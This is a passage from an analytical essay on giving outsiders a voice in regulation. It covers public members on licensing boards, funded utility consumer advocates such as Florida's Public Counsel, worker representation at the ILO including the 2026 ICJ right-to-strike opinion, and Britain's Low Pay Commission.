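In 1989 the members failed to renew the quotas. Prices fell sharply, and by 1992 they were at their lowest level in twenty years, according to Foli. The producing countries then wanted quotas back, but the importers preferred free trade. Although the importers had long had the votes to demand free trade, coffee drinkers did not get it until their governments also wanted it.

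### Public members on licensing boards

A licensing board decides who may practise an occupation and what counts as practising it. In most American states its members come largely from the occupation, because they know the work. But they also gain if fewer people can compete with them. Many boards therefore include one or more public members, who come from outside the occupation and have a vote.

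In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth identified 1,790 occupational licensing boards across the United States. The law required 1,515 of them, or 85 percent, to have a majority of members licensed in the occupation the board regulated.

North Carolina's dental board had eight members. Dentists elected six from among themselves, hygienists elected one of their own, and the governor appointed a consumer. Even with the hygienist's support, the consumer would lose to the dentists six to two. State law also barred the consumer from voting on whether to issue, renew or revoke a dentist's licence, and these decisions were much of the board's main business.

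In the 1990s dentists in the state began whitening teeth, which was profitable. By about 2003 people who weren't dentists were doing it for less, often in shopping malls and salons. Dentists complained to the board, and most of them were more concerned about the low prices than about danger to customers. Eight of the ten dentists who served on the board in this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

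The board responded by sending at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It wrote to mall operators suggesting that they expel whitening kiosks, and it persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn salons. The competitors stopped offering whitening. The law on dentistry didn't mention teeth whitening, and the board never asked a court or another state body to decide whether the law covered it.

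The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged North Carolina's dental board with breaking antitrust law. The board replied that it was part of the state, and American antitrust law generally lets states restrict competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises what it does.

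The court said the supervisor must review the substance of a decision that restricts competition, not just the board's procedure. The supervisor must also be able to veto or change the decision, and can't compete in the same market. A consumer with one vote in eight meets only the last of these conditions. She doesn't compete with the dentists, but she can't block or change a decision they agree on.

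Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the decision would cause a lot of trouble. States had staffed their medical and dental boards with practitioners since long before 2015, and he didn't see how they could tell what counted as control. His worry is reasonable. Dentists have no majority on a board with four dentists and four public members, but they still control it if three of the public members assume the dentists know best.

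The FTC's staff said in guidance later that year that practitioners could control a board without a majority, for example through a veto or through tradition and practice. Adding public members may therefore not be enough to restore immunity, and it may not protect customers either. A lay member who hears from several dentists that whitening kits burn people's gums has no easy way to tell whether they are protecting patients or their own fees. She would need an independent expert, which is one reason to pay for an advocate with her own staff.

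Professional boards raise concerns about discipline as well as competition. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth describes meetings of Tennessee's boards that she observed, and argues that boards tend to be strict about admitting people to a profession and lenient with dangerous practitioners already in it. A public member could be especially valuable in a disciplinary case, where sympathy for a colleague may affect the other members' judgement. But whether a doctor's prescribing was reckless is also a technical question, and the doctors on the board are best placed to answer it for the public member.

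The first problem with consumer seats on licensing boards is that there are too few of them, which a state can fix by appointing more public members. The next problem is that public members lack expertise. Mississippi tried a different solution in 2017, setting up a commission of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state to review new rules from boards that practitioners control. These officials have real authority and can ask their staff for advice, but they also have to win elections, and dentists are much easier to organise for a campaign than consumers who want lower prices.

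## Funded consumer advocates who can appeal

Since the early 1970s, 33 American states have created a consumer advocate, a publicly funded office that represents customers when a regulator decides what a utility, such as an electricity company, may charge. These offices are better equipped than a public member of a dental board, who has to judge technical claims without any staff. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) reports that in 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. The insiders here are a monopoly and its regulator rather than a group of rivals, but customers still have the usual problem that no household will hire a lawyer to save a few dollars a year.

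### From the request to the order

A rate case usually begins when a utility's costs have risen and it asks the state's utility commission to let it raise prices. The utility files its accounts and its experts' testimony. The advocate has a right to everything the utility files and can demand more documents. Her staff look for spending that customers shouldn't have to cover, and she hires outside experts to testify against it. The hearing resembles a trial, and each side's lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses.

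The parties can also negotiate a settlement, often only days before the hearing, and ask the commission to approve it. If they don't settle, the commissioners decide how much of the utility's investment and spending customers must pay for, what return shareholders may earn, and how to divide the bill among households, shops and factories. A party that dislikes the order can appeal to a state court.

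Much of the argument is about the allowed return on equity, the yearly profit that the commission builds into prices, expressed as a percentage of the shareholders' money in the business. If shareholders have $1 billion in a utility and the allowed return is 10 percent, the commission sets prices meant to produce a profit of $100 million a year.

In a 2006 case the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an extra $337 million a year and a return of 11 percent. The state's advocate, the Citizens Utility Board, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's own staff recommended 10.19 percent. The commissioners allowed 10.045 percent, which was less than their staff had recommended, though they didn't adopt the expert's figure.

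A commission has to base its decision on the evidence and explain why one position is more reasonable than another. If it doesn't, a court can overturn the order. Commissioners therefore take a risk if they don't answer good testimony that an advocate has put in the record.

### Savings and transfers

Fremeth and colleagues studied 1,349 major rate reviews of 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007, in states with and without advocates. In states with an advocate, a utility was 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in a given year, compared with an average chance of about 28 percent. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities put off asking for more money when they expect a fight, and keep their costs down so they need to ask less often.

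Customers benefit from this when costs are rising. But when interest rates are falling, as they were for most of the period, a utility that avoids the commission can keep a generous return it won years earlier. A commission can open a review itself, but advocates rarely persuade it to do so.

When reviews did happen, commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower. The average utility in 2007 had $1.75 billion of equity, so the difference was worth about $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 percent of its operating income. Spread evenly over all customers, that takes $6.12 a year off a household's bill.

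An advocate also lowered household prices relative to business prices. On average, utilities charged households 1.38 times as much per unit of electricity, and an advocate reduced that ratio by 0.12. This was worth $42 a year to a household, seven times as much as the utility's lower return. But Fremeth and colleagues calculated the $42 by holding the average price of electricity constant, so businesses pay all of it. On these figures, about seven-eighths of a household's gain from having an advocate comes from other customers, and one-eighth from the utility.

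In some states the advocate doesn't represent a hairdresser, even though she lacks the trade association and lawyers that let a car factory look after itself. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) examined the laws that created 31 of these offices. Sixteen covered every class of customer, and the other 15 covered either households alone or households and commercial customers. Households also lose some of their $42 when shops and factories raise prices to cover their own electricity bills.

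The true split could be very different from seven-eighths. The $42 estimate depends on only three states, because no others created an advocate in the years for which Fremeth and colleagues had prices by type of customer. The $6.12 estimate uses more data, but it leaves out any wasteful investment that an advocate kept off the bill, which the researchers couldn't measure.

### Would those states have been tougher anyway?

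States that create an advocate may differ from other states in ways that also lower returns. Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied 46 states from 1970 to 1995 and found that states were more likely to create an advocate where fuel costs had jumped, where industry used a lot of the electricity, and where more people lived in cities. Politics mattered even more. A state was about four times as likely to create an advocate in a given year when Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature.

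Among those Democratic governments, the ones least sure of re-election were the most likely to act. Holburn and Vanden Bergh judged a government's prospects by its party's recent record of holding power. They estimate that the least secure Democratic governments had about a 20 percent chance of acting in a given year, compared with less than 1 percent for the most secure. They argue that a party expecting to lose power wanted to leave customers a defender whom its successors would find hard to remove. This seems to have worked, since Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate.

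These politics also make the advocate's effect hard to measure. Voters angry enough to get an advocate may have won better results even without one, through tougher commissioners. The residents in the Model Cities may also have won better results anyway.

Fremeth and colleagues deal with part of this by comparing each state with itself over time. If Vermont has always been harder on utilities than Alabama, that difference does not affect the estimate. They also adjust for measurable factors that change over time, such as fuel costs, interest rates, party control and the commissioners' experience. Correcting for utilities' tendency to make requests when they expect a favorable decision raises the estimated effect on returns from 0.33 to 0.45 points.

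These adjustments can't remove the effect of a change in public mood that arrives with the advocate. To address this, Fremeth and colleagues used state ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints about government. States with an ombudsman are more likely to have an advocate, and ombudsmen don't take part in rate cases. Using only the variation in advocates that ombudsmen predict, Fremeth and colleagues estimated a bigger effect, of 0.83 points. But they explain the link by saying that both offices reflect a pro-consumer mood, which could also influence commissioners directly. So the test doesn't solve the problem, and they accept that they may not have isolated the advocate's effect accurately.

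When each state is compared with itself, states that had an advocate throughout also provide little evidence about the effect of creating one. Fremeth and colleagues list sixteen states as creating one after 1980. Seven of those did so in 1981, which leaves only one year of data from before the change. One of the seven is Indiana, whose first advocate Holburn and Vanden Bergh date to 1945. The Illinois case shows how an advocate can lower a return, and a modest average effect is plausible, but the estimate of 0.45 is much less certain than it looks.

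### Florida's settlements

Florida set up its advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, in 1974. One lawyer, Jack Shreve, ran it for more than 25 years, and he preferred to negotiate directly with utilities. *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, by the economist Stephen Littlechild (2006), examined about 300 decisions on telephone, gas and electricity prices. From 1976 to 2002, Shreve's office settled more than 30 percent of the reviews of utilities' earnings and 5 percent of other cases. The earnings settlements produced over three-quarters of the rate cuts from those reviews, and the average cut was seven times as large with a settlement as without one.

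Both sides may have negotiated mainly when there was a lot of money to give back, so the sevenfold gap doesn't measure Shreve's skill. Littlechild (2007), in *The Bird in Hand*, therefore went through the fourteen electricity settlements from 1986 to 2005 and asked what the commission would have done without them. He concluded that the settlements had saved customers more than $3 billion, and that up to three-quarters of those savings might not have occurred otherwise, though he calls these judgements subjective. The office had about 15 staff and a yearly budget of about $2.5 million, so it would have been good value for money even if he was wrong about most of the savings.

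The largest cut, in 1999, shows how uncertain such judgements are. Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's biggest utility, agreed to cut rates by $350 million a year and to share revenue above a certain level, which brought the average benefit to about $423 million. The commission's staff had calculated that FPL could afford between $515 million and $556 million. On those figures the Public Counsel settled for too little, but three months earlier the commission had decided to let FPL use its extra earnings to write off old assets, with no rate cut at all.

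Utilities agreed to such large cuts because the advocate could offer them things the commission couldn't. In 1999 the Public Counsel promised not to seek another cut in FPL's rates for three years. In 2000 Tampa Electric agreed to refund $13 million, and the Public Counsel and a group of industrial users agreed to drop an appeal in the Florida Supreme Court. A right to appeal can therefore be worth money to customers even if the advocate never takes a case to judgment.

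Part of the rate cuts came from accounting changes. Two settlements in 2002 reduced rates by $250 million and $125 million a year, and half of each reduction came from recording less depreciation. Customers pay for a power station through depreciation, so recording less now leaves more of the cost to later customers. Some settlements also stopped utilities from adding to their reserves for storm damage and let them charge customers after a storm instead. Nobody represented future customers in the negotiations, and *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation* estimates from Florida data that the advocate and the utilities both gave more weight to the immediate change in rates than to the future.

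Some present customers also did better than others. From 1996, several settlements divided the money according to each customer's electricity use instead of peak demand, the commission's usual measure. This benefited factories that run day and night, because they use a lot of electricity relative to their peak demand. Littlechild puts the cost to households at about $118 million, but thinks they were still much better off because the total cuts were much larger than they would otherwise have been.

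This is the opposite of the tilt that Fremeth and colleagues found, and who took part in the talks may help to explain it. Littlechild estimates that taking a limited part in a large case cost $10,000 to $15,000, plus $5,000 to $10,000 for an expert. Large users could easily justify that expense, so they often joined the talks and signed the settlements.

The talks are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the advocate got a good deal. In 2002 a hospital association that had argued for a $475 million cut refused to sign the $250 million settlement with FPL. Littlechild reports rumours that the Public Counsel would have asked for about as much as the hospitals at a hearing, but he hadn't yet filed a figure, so nobody could tell how much he had conceded. The hospitals appealed to the Florida Supreme Court. The Public Counsel opposed them, arguing that other customers could lose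 the cut they already had, and the court ruled that the hospitals lacked standing because they hadn't applied for a rate case themselves.

Other consumer groups have also objected to the Public Counsel's deals. In 2013, several asked the commission to delay a settlement he had signed with Duke Energy over a closed nuclear plant and another that Duke never built (WFSU 2013).

### Data centres and a deal without the advocate

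In February 2025 FPL asked for another rate increase. Data centres were one subject of dispute, because other customers may have to pay for the power plants built to supply them if they use less electricity than expected. FPL at first proposed a separate tariff for data centres, with rates more than 65 percent higher, according to the Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors utilities. An expert for the Florida Office of Public Counsel testified that this proposal would protect other customers.

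On 8 August, three days before the hearing, FPL announced a deal in principle with large customers. They included Walmart, an association of industrial users, and a new group representing data-centre developers, E&E News reported in *Florida regulators agree to halt utility rate case hearing*. The Public Counsel was not part of the deal. Under its terms, data centres smaller than 50 megawatts could stay on the cheaper tariff. The Energy and Policy Institute calculated that small businesses could pay over $75 million more the next year, three times the increase in FPL's first plan. The Public Counsel's expert said the new terms would weaken consumer protection.

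Florida Power & Light (FPL) defended the settlement in *FPL rate settlement reduces request by nearly a third* (2025) and promised to limit average bill increases to 2 percent a year. In *FL Advocates Slam FPL’s Secret Settlement* (2025), Food & Water Watch objected to the halt in public hearings and to "backroom deals". The Public Counsel and several consumer and environmental groups then filed a rival settlement. According to Ritchie's *Public counsel, groups opposing Florida rate hike settlement file their own deal* (2025), it would have cut the original $2.5 billion request by nearly half, but FPL rejected it.

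The commission heard 52 witnesses in October and unanimously approved FPL's version in November, letting the company collect an extra $6.9 billion over four years. Some commissioners were concerned that the Public Counsel hadn't signed it, and one called it "not the dream settlement", according to E&E News' *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement*.

The settlement also weakened one of the opponents' main arguments. FPL had justified new solar plants and batteries with a method for estimating the risk of power shortages, and three of the groups spent 70 pages of their brief attacking that method. The settlement included solar plants and batteries but named no method. The Public Counsel and the groups argued that nothing in the record except the method could justify the spending. In April 2026, the Florida Public Service Commission (2026) ruled that it hadn't relied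 on the method and so had nothing to reconsider. Opponents have appealed to the Florida Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in June 2026.

Settlements had been the Public Counsel's best tool, partly because the commission liked to approve what the parties had agreed. That preference now helped FPL bypass him. FPL had tried this before, and an earlier Public Counsel had accused it of using a deal with large users to shift $50 million of costs onto households and small businesses, Utility Dive reported. Still, FPL cut its original request by nearly a third, and the prospect of facing the Public Counsel's experts at a hearing may be part of the reason.

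### What the office adds to a seat

A funded consumer advocate has the information, the place in negotiations and the right to sue that regulatory tripartism would give a public interest group. She also has a budget to hire the economist that the New Deal's consumer board needed. Unlike a board member, she doesn't have to win a vote for her evidence to be considered, because the commission must address it in an order that a court can review.

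That last advantage depends on the law the office works under. Britain has given similar bodies money and procedural rights, but Fremeth and colleagues don't assume that an advocate there would have the same effect, because British regulators don't have to account for an advocate's claims in their final decisions.

The office has no veto, as the FPL case showed, and its independence is limited. A legislative committee appoints Florida's Public Counsel, who needs reappointment every year. A utility with enough allies on that committee could get a less aggressive Public Counsel without having the office abolished.

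## Labour tripartism and the International Labour Organization

Workers can strike, whereas a consumer advocate can appeal against a rate increase but can't get households to switch off their electricity until the utility gives in. Organised workers also have a formal role in writing international treaties through the International Labour Organization (ILO), which has given employers and workers votes alongside governments since 1919. No consumer group has a comparable role in such a body. The ILO's constitution, drafted amid a wave of strikes and soon after the Russian Revolution, stated that bad working conditions caused "unrest so great that the peace and harmony of the world are imperilled".

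So workers' ability to cause trouble helped them get seats. It is less clear whether they can use the seats well without that ability. A long dispute inside the ILO over the right to strike, which reached the International Court of Justice, offers some evidence.

### How the ILO makes a convention

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends four delegates to the yearly International Labour Conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against her own government. The Conference adopts non-binding recommendations and conventions, which are treaties that bind the states that ratify them.

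The Governing Body, the ILO's executive, decides which subjects the Conference will take up. It has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, as the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) explains. A committee drawn from all three groups then drafts the convention, with votes weighted so that each group has a third of the total. This normally takes two Conferences, one to settle the principles and the next the details. *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026* (Joyce, 2026) credits this procedure to Alfred O'Rahilly, an Irish government delegate who proposed it in 1925.

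Finally the whole Conference votes, and the convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 187 states send full delegations and everyone votes, there are 748 votes, and 499 are enough. The support a convention needs from governments, which have 374 votes, depends on what the other two groups do:

| Position of the employers' and workers' groups | Government votes needed to pass |
|---|---|
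| Both in favour | 125 (33%) |
| One in favour, one against | 312 (83%) |
| One in favour, one abstaining | 187 (50%) |
| Both against | Cannot pass |

A united employers' group has a quarter of the votes. To block a convention that the workers want, it needs another 63 votes from governments, just over a sixth of their total. Thirty-two governments are enough if each casts both its votes against the convention. The workers' group can block a convention in the same way.

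The final vote and ratification affect the bargaining over a convention's text. In the drafting committee, the workers and just over half the governments can outvote the employers on every clause. But if the employers dislike the result enough, they can try to defeat the whole convention in the final vote, or lobby governments at home not to ratify it.

Abstentions make a convention easier to pass, as the table shows, but they can also defeat one because they don't count towards the quorum. In 2005 a convention on work in fishing failed despite a vote of 288 to 8 in favour, because the 296 votes cast were one short of the quorum. Many employers were among the 139 delegates who abstained. The Conference adopted a revised version two years later.

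The Governing Body needs only a simple majority to make a decision. If all 56 members vote, the workers can outvote a united employers' group with the support of 15 of the 28 governments. Workers therefore have a better chance of getting a contested decision through the Governing Body than through the Conference.

Governments also have some influence over who sits in the other groups, because each nominates its country's employer and worker delegates, in agreement with the most representative organisations. In 1921 the largest Dutch union federation objected because the government had chosen a workers' delegate backed by three smaller federations. The next year the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with the government, since the three together had more members than it did. The agreement rule makes it harder for a government to appoint a compliant delegate, but it helps much less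 where unions are weak or the state runs them.

### How it supervises one

The ILO can't fine a government for breaking a convention. It relies on reports, criticism and embarrassment, and different bodies supply each of these.

Governments that have ratified a convention report regularly on how they apply it. The Committee of Experts, 20 people whom the Governing Body appoints as individuals, reads these reports along with comments from unions and employers' associations. If it finds a serious problem, it publishes an "observation". Each year at the Conference, the Committee on Standards, which includes delegates from all three groups, chooses some of these observations and discusses them publicly with the governments concerned.

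A union or an employers' association can also start a case. Complaints about trade union rights usually go to the Committee on Freedom of Association, which has 18 members, six each from governments, employers and workers. If the committee finds a violation, it makes recommendations, and the Governing Body can ask the government to report how it has acted on them. For the most serious cases, the Governing Body can appoint a commission of inquiry.

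A workers' delegate has a vote on the text and several ways to complain when a government ignores it. But the employers' and workers' groups must agree on which cases are discussed publicly.

### The employers' boycott

Convention No. 87, which the Conference adopted in 1948, protects the right of workers and employers to form organisations and "to organise their administration and activities". It doesn't mention strikes, but the supervisory bodies gradually read a right to strike into it. In 1959 the Committee of Experts said only that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1992 it considered that the right to organise activities included strikes. The Committee on Freedom of Association's view developed similarly, and it linked the right to strike to the convention in a Greek case in 1977.

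Employers had a third of the seats on the Committee on Freedom of Association but no group of their own on the Committee of Experts. From 1989, the employers' representatives on the Committee on Standards openly disputed both the right to strike and the experts' authority to interpret the convention. Their complaint about procedure was reasonable, because a committee of lawyers had developed detailed rules on strikes over several decades without a vote that employers might have been able to block.

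In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases that involved Convention No. 87 or referred to a right to strike. Employers and workers couldn't agree on a list of cases, so for the first time in the dispute the Committee on Standards examined no cases of non-compliance. Governments that might have had to answer for forced labour or child labour, which other conventions cover, therefore also avoided examination.

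The next year the employers asked the experts to state in their reports that the ILO's tripartite bodies hadn't approved their views. In 2015 the employers' and workers' groups issued a joint statement that, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), left the legal question open. The Committee on Standards examined cases again but left the right to strike out of its conclusions on individual cases under Convention No. 87.

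The employers got this silence without winning a vote. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* argues that their repeated objections also let them claim that "the ILO" was divided, which weakened an interpretation that courts elsewhere had relied on. Any group whose cooperation a body needs for its ordinary work can obtain something by withholding that cooperation, even without a majority of the votes.

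### The referral to the Court

Under the ILO's constitution, disputes over the meaning of a convention go to the International Court of Justice. In July 2023 the leader of the workers' group asked the Governing Body to send the question there, according to a Governing Body paper (ILO, 2023). The Governing Body agreed in November, over the objections of the employers' group and several governments.

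The employers wanted the Conference to settle the matter. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) argued in *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* that a referral undermined the Conference's authority and wouldn't fill the gap in the ILO's rules on strikes. It has a point that judges are poorly placed to write a labour code. But the employers' preference also matched their voting strength. A new convention on strikes would need a two-thirds majority at the Conference, where the employers could block it with the help of 32 governments. A referral needed only a majority of the Governing Body.

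The workers' first draft had a second question, on whether the Committee of Experts could decide that the convention protected strikes and specify the limits of that right. They gave up this question in the draft that the Governing Body voted on.

The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* reports the arguments made at the hearings in October 2025. Harold Koh, representing the International Trade Union Confederation, told the judges that if they ruled that the treaty did not protect the right to strike, employers would contest the right country by country, starting where courts were compliant and civil society was weak. Rita Yip, for the employers, called such arguments "inflammatory and alarmist" and said that national laws already protected strikes. Her colleague Roberto Suárez Santos argued that national rules on strikes differ too much for judges to resolve the differences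 by reading an abstract right into a treaty.

Wolters Kluwer lists 21 states that sided with the workers and six, including Japan, Switzerland and Panama, that sided with the employers. The 21 include the United States, which withdrew its written arguments a month before the hearings. The employers therefore had little government support, though the states that chose to take part may not be typical of the ILO's members.

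### What the Court decided

On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It started from the ordinary meaning of "activities", which is broad enough to include strikes, and from the convention's definition of a workers' organisation as one that furthers and defends workers' interests. It then looked at other treaties. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expressly protects the right to strike, and all but eight of the states that had ratified Convention No. 87 were parties to the Covenant.

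The Court refused to give special weight to the drafting history, as some participants wanted it to do because that history recorded what governments, employers and workers had said to each other. It applied the usual rules for interpreting treaties, which focus on the states that are parties and how they have behaved since. Employers and workers help to make ILO conventions but aren't parties to them. Employers could therefore help to block a convention, but their objections counted for much less once states had ratified it. The same rule could also hurt workers in a future case.

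The Court said that a significant majority of states accepted the right, but that some had clearly opposed it, so it could not treat later practice as a common understanding. It used the majority's practice only to confirm a conclusion it had already reached by other means.

Judge Peter Tomka, in dissent, thought the convention protected the formation and internal running of organisations but not particular forms of economic pressure. Judge Xue Hanqin called the result "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, supports the Court's conclusion but questions how it dealt with state consent.

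The opinion isn't binding, and the Court expressly left open the content, scope and conditions of the right to strike. It therefore didn't decide what Suárez Santos had said were the difficult questions: whether nurses or civil servants may strike, whether workers may strike in support of another union, and how much notice a government can demand.

Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a workers' rights organisation, argues in *The ICJ upholds a right to strike under Convention No. 87* that the Court also rejected the employers' challenge to the Committee of Experts. This reading goes a little too far. The Court said it could give "great weight" to the supervisory bodies' conclusions, which helps the experts, but added that it had no obligation to follow them. It also declined to restore the question about these bodies' powers that the Governing Body had dropped. The employers can accept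 that a right to strike exists and still dispute every limit the experts put on governments.

### Reactions since

The ITUC (2026), the union confederation that Koh represented, welcomed the opinion and said it restored legal certainty. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, is more restrained. He thinks the opinion mainly prevented damage, since a "no" could have unsettled decades of rulings by other courts, including the European Court of Human Rights. He doubts that the European court will now overturn its own more restrictive decisions, such as those accepting Britain's ban on secondary strikes and Germany's ban on strikes by civil servants. He also finds it ironic that the employers' own "strike" in 2012 led to the opinion.

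Unions soon began using the opinion at home. Wilson (2026), in *Could Bill C-39 strike powers breach an ILO treaty?*, reports a claim that restrictions on strikes could put Canada in breach of the convention, which it ratified in 1972. In December 2026 a Philippine union coalition cited the opinion when it asked Congress to ban dismissals, blacklisting and damages claims over peaceful strikes, according to Daily Tribune's *Labor group seeks stronger protection for striking workers* (2026). The Philippine Supreme Court had just rejected a sugar company's claim for 64.76 million pesos over a 14-day strike. The coalition's president worried that, before voting to strike, workers would still consider whether they could afford to defend such a case.

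The ILO's Committee on Standards met less than two weeks after the opinion. Joyce, an Irish union official who attended the Conference, reports that it examined 23 country cases. While it was discussing Panama, the headquarters of a Panamanian union whose leaders were taking part was raided, and the workers' group called this a reprisal. The ILO expected its Governing Body to consider the opinion in November 2026. A Leiden Law Blog post published before that meeting suggested that most governments would want to end the dispute but that the employers might not.

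Ratifying the convention has never guaranteed much in practice. It has 157 ratifications, yet Wolters Kluwer cites an ITUC index that found restrictions or bans on strikes in 131 countries in 2025, or 87 percent of those surveyed. The ITUC is a union body with an interest in the result, and the total includes countries that only narrowly limit strikes by some workers as well as those that ban all strikes. Still, the figure suggests that the opinion will help most where national courts are already willing to consider it.

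### Power outside the room

The title of Novitz and Hendy's *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (2026) sums up the unions' view. The Court similarly called strikes one of the main tools workers use to promote their interests. The possibility of a strike also affects meetings where nobody mentions it.

Suppose a strike would cost an employer €100,000 a day and last ten days. If the employer thinks refusing a demand carries a 30 percent risk of a strike, refusal costs it €300,000 on average, so it should accept any demand that costs less. Now suppose a new law lets the employer sue strikers for its losses. Workers become afraid to strike, and the risk falls to 3 percent. The workers' delegate can make the same arguments from her seat as before, but she can now expect to win only concessions worth up to €30,000.

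The threat of a strike has limits. Strikers lose their wages, so an employer won't believe workers will walk out over something trivial. A strike can also hurt people who have no seat, such as patients whose operations are postponed. Workers whose strikes cause the most disruption, such as train drivers, have much more of this power than cleaners.

The evidence that seats depend on this power is indirect, because nobody has given two similar groups of workers the same seats and let only one of them strike. The claim fits the contrast between German worker directors, who hardly changed pay, and American unions, whose members earn clearly more than other workers, though some of that gap may exist because unions organise better-paying firms. It also fits the employers' boycott of 2012, which gained them more than 23 years of objections in committee had.

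Most outsiders who might want a seat in an agreement among powerful parties have no equivalent of labour to withhold. A family with a contaminated well, for example, can't go on strike against a weedkiller company. If such people get a seat, they may need another source of pressure, such as a right to sue or an ally the insiders can't do without.

### Workers whom the workers' seat leaves out

The ILO estimated in 2018 that about two billion people, more than 60 percent of the world's workers, were in informal employment. They include street vendors, waste pickers and farm labourers without contracts, and few of them belong to a union. A street vendor has little leverage when she stops work, because the loss falls mostly on her. The workers' delegates who represent these people at the International Labour Conference usually come from federations of employees in factories, offices and public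 services.

Domestic workers had the same problem. They usually work alone in private homes, and one who goes on strike may lose her room as well as her job. In 2006 domestic workers' organisations and their supporters met in Amsterdam and began planning an international network. In 2008 the Governing Body put domestic work on the agenda for the 2010 Conference. The network had no right to vote there. An international union federation for food, farm and hotel workers hosted the network, and its members persuaded national unions to include domestic workers in their delegations to Geneva, while others attended as observers. The sociologist Jennifer Fish followed the campaign and describes it in *Domestic Workers of the World Unite!* (2017).

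In June 2011 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 189 by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions. Among other protections, it gives domestic workers a right to at least 24 consecutive hours of rest each week. Domestic workers helped to negotiate the convention, but they did so using places lent by unions that already held them, and a union that saw them as competition could have refused.

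Their success may also have been easier because the employers' group represents business federations, and most domestic workers work for households, which have no federation. Business had less to lose than it would from a convention on, say, temporary factory staff. Ratification has been slower, and only around forty states had ratified by 2025.

In June 2026 the Conference adopted Convention No. 193, on people who find work through digital platforms. According to Joyce, who was in the workers' group on the drafting committee, it applies to all platform workers and bases their protection on the work they actually do, regardless of how they are classified in their contracts. It also gives them rights to information and human review when algorithms manage them. However, governments need only consider extending social protection to everyone. The same Conference called for stronger representation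 of women in domestic and informal work, which suggests the delegates knew they didn't fully represent these women themselves.

### When unions protect some workers from others

A union that is loyal to its members may still harm workers outside it. In *Social Democracy Inside Out* (2007) and an earlier article, the political scientist David Rueda divides workers into insiders, who have secure jobs, and outsiders, who are unemployed or in insecure jobs. Even his insiders would have no say in a typical agreement among employers.

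Secure workers want laws that make dismissal difficult. Insecure workers would gain more from training and help in finding work, but secure workers pay for these programmes through taxes and might face more competition because of them. Since secure workers are better organised and more likely to support social democratic parties, Rueda expects those parties to put secure workers first. Using data on 16 rich democracies from 1973 to 1995, he found that left-wing governments were associated with stronger job protection but not with more spending on programmes to get people into work.

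This could happen without bad faith. In a hypothetical factory, 900 permanent workers elect the union's leaders and 100 temporary workers don't. Management offers each permanent worker an extra €500 a year and promises to dismiss temporary workers first if orders fall. A leader who refuses may lose the next election. If she accepts, she is doing what her members want, so she hasn't been captured, but anyone who assumes she represents all 1,000 workers will be misled.

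Rueda's argument has weaknesses. People move between secure and insecure work, and the two kinds of worker often share a household, so an insecure worker may support job protection because she hopes to have it soon or because her husband has it now. Unions also have a selfish reason to help insecure workers, whose low pay can undercut their members. It is hard to tell from country-level data which motive is stronger, and Rueda's data end before much of the growth in temporary work. His argument is most convincing as a warning against assuming that one seat can represent all workers.

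### The Low Pay Commission

Britain's Low Pay Commission is a useful test because most of the people it affects don't belong to a union. The government set it up in 1997 to recommend a national minimum wage. Three of its nine members have a union background, three have an employer background, and three, including the chair, are independent. Members sit as individuals and don't take instructions. If it came to a vote, either side would need two of the three independents to win, so both have reason to bring evidence that would persuade a neutral economist. In practice, the commission's recommendations have nearly always been unanimous.

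The Low Pay Commission's first report recommended £3.60 an hour for adults, while unions had asked for more than £4. The government accepted this rate, and the minimum wage began in April 1999. *Minimum Wages and Firm Profitability* (Mirko Draca, Stephen Machin and John Van Reenen, 2011) compared firms that had many low-paid workers before the change with firms that had few. Wages rose in the low-paying firms and profits fell. The minimum wage therefore moved money from owners to workers, which worker directors on German boards don't seem to have done.

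Many economists had expected large job losses, but most studies found little or none. David Metcalf reviewed these studies in 2008, though he had been a member of the commission. Care homes for the elderly were a partial exception. Machin, Alan Manning and Lupin Rahman found a big rise in wages there and some loss of jobs and hours.

These studies measure the effect of the minimum wage, which ministers could have set without giving anybody a seat. A rough comparison comes from 2015, when the finance minister, George Osborne, announced a higher minimum of £7.20 for workers aged 25 and over, from the following April, without waiting for the commission to recommend it. The commission's latest recommendation had been £6.70. The government then set a target for the wage relative to typical earnings, and the commission advised on how fast to reach it. The share of employees earning less than two-thirds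 of the median hourly wage had stayed at around a fifth since the 1990s, but by 2023 it was below a tenth.

Low-paid workers gained a great deal when Osborne went further than the tripartite commission had. The commission's need for agreement between unions and employers may have made it too cautious. But Osborne could risk going further partly because the commission had spent 16 years gathering evidence that moderate increases led to few job losses. Its unanimity probably also helped the minimum wage survive, since the Conservatives, who had opposed the policy in the 1990s, had dropped their opposition by 2000.

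## ICANN and the limits of an open process

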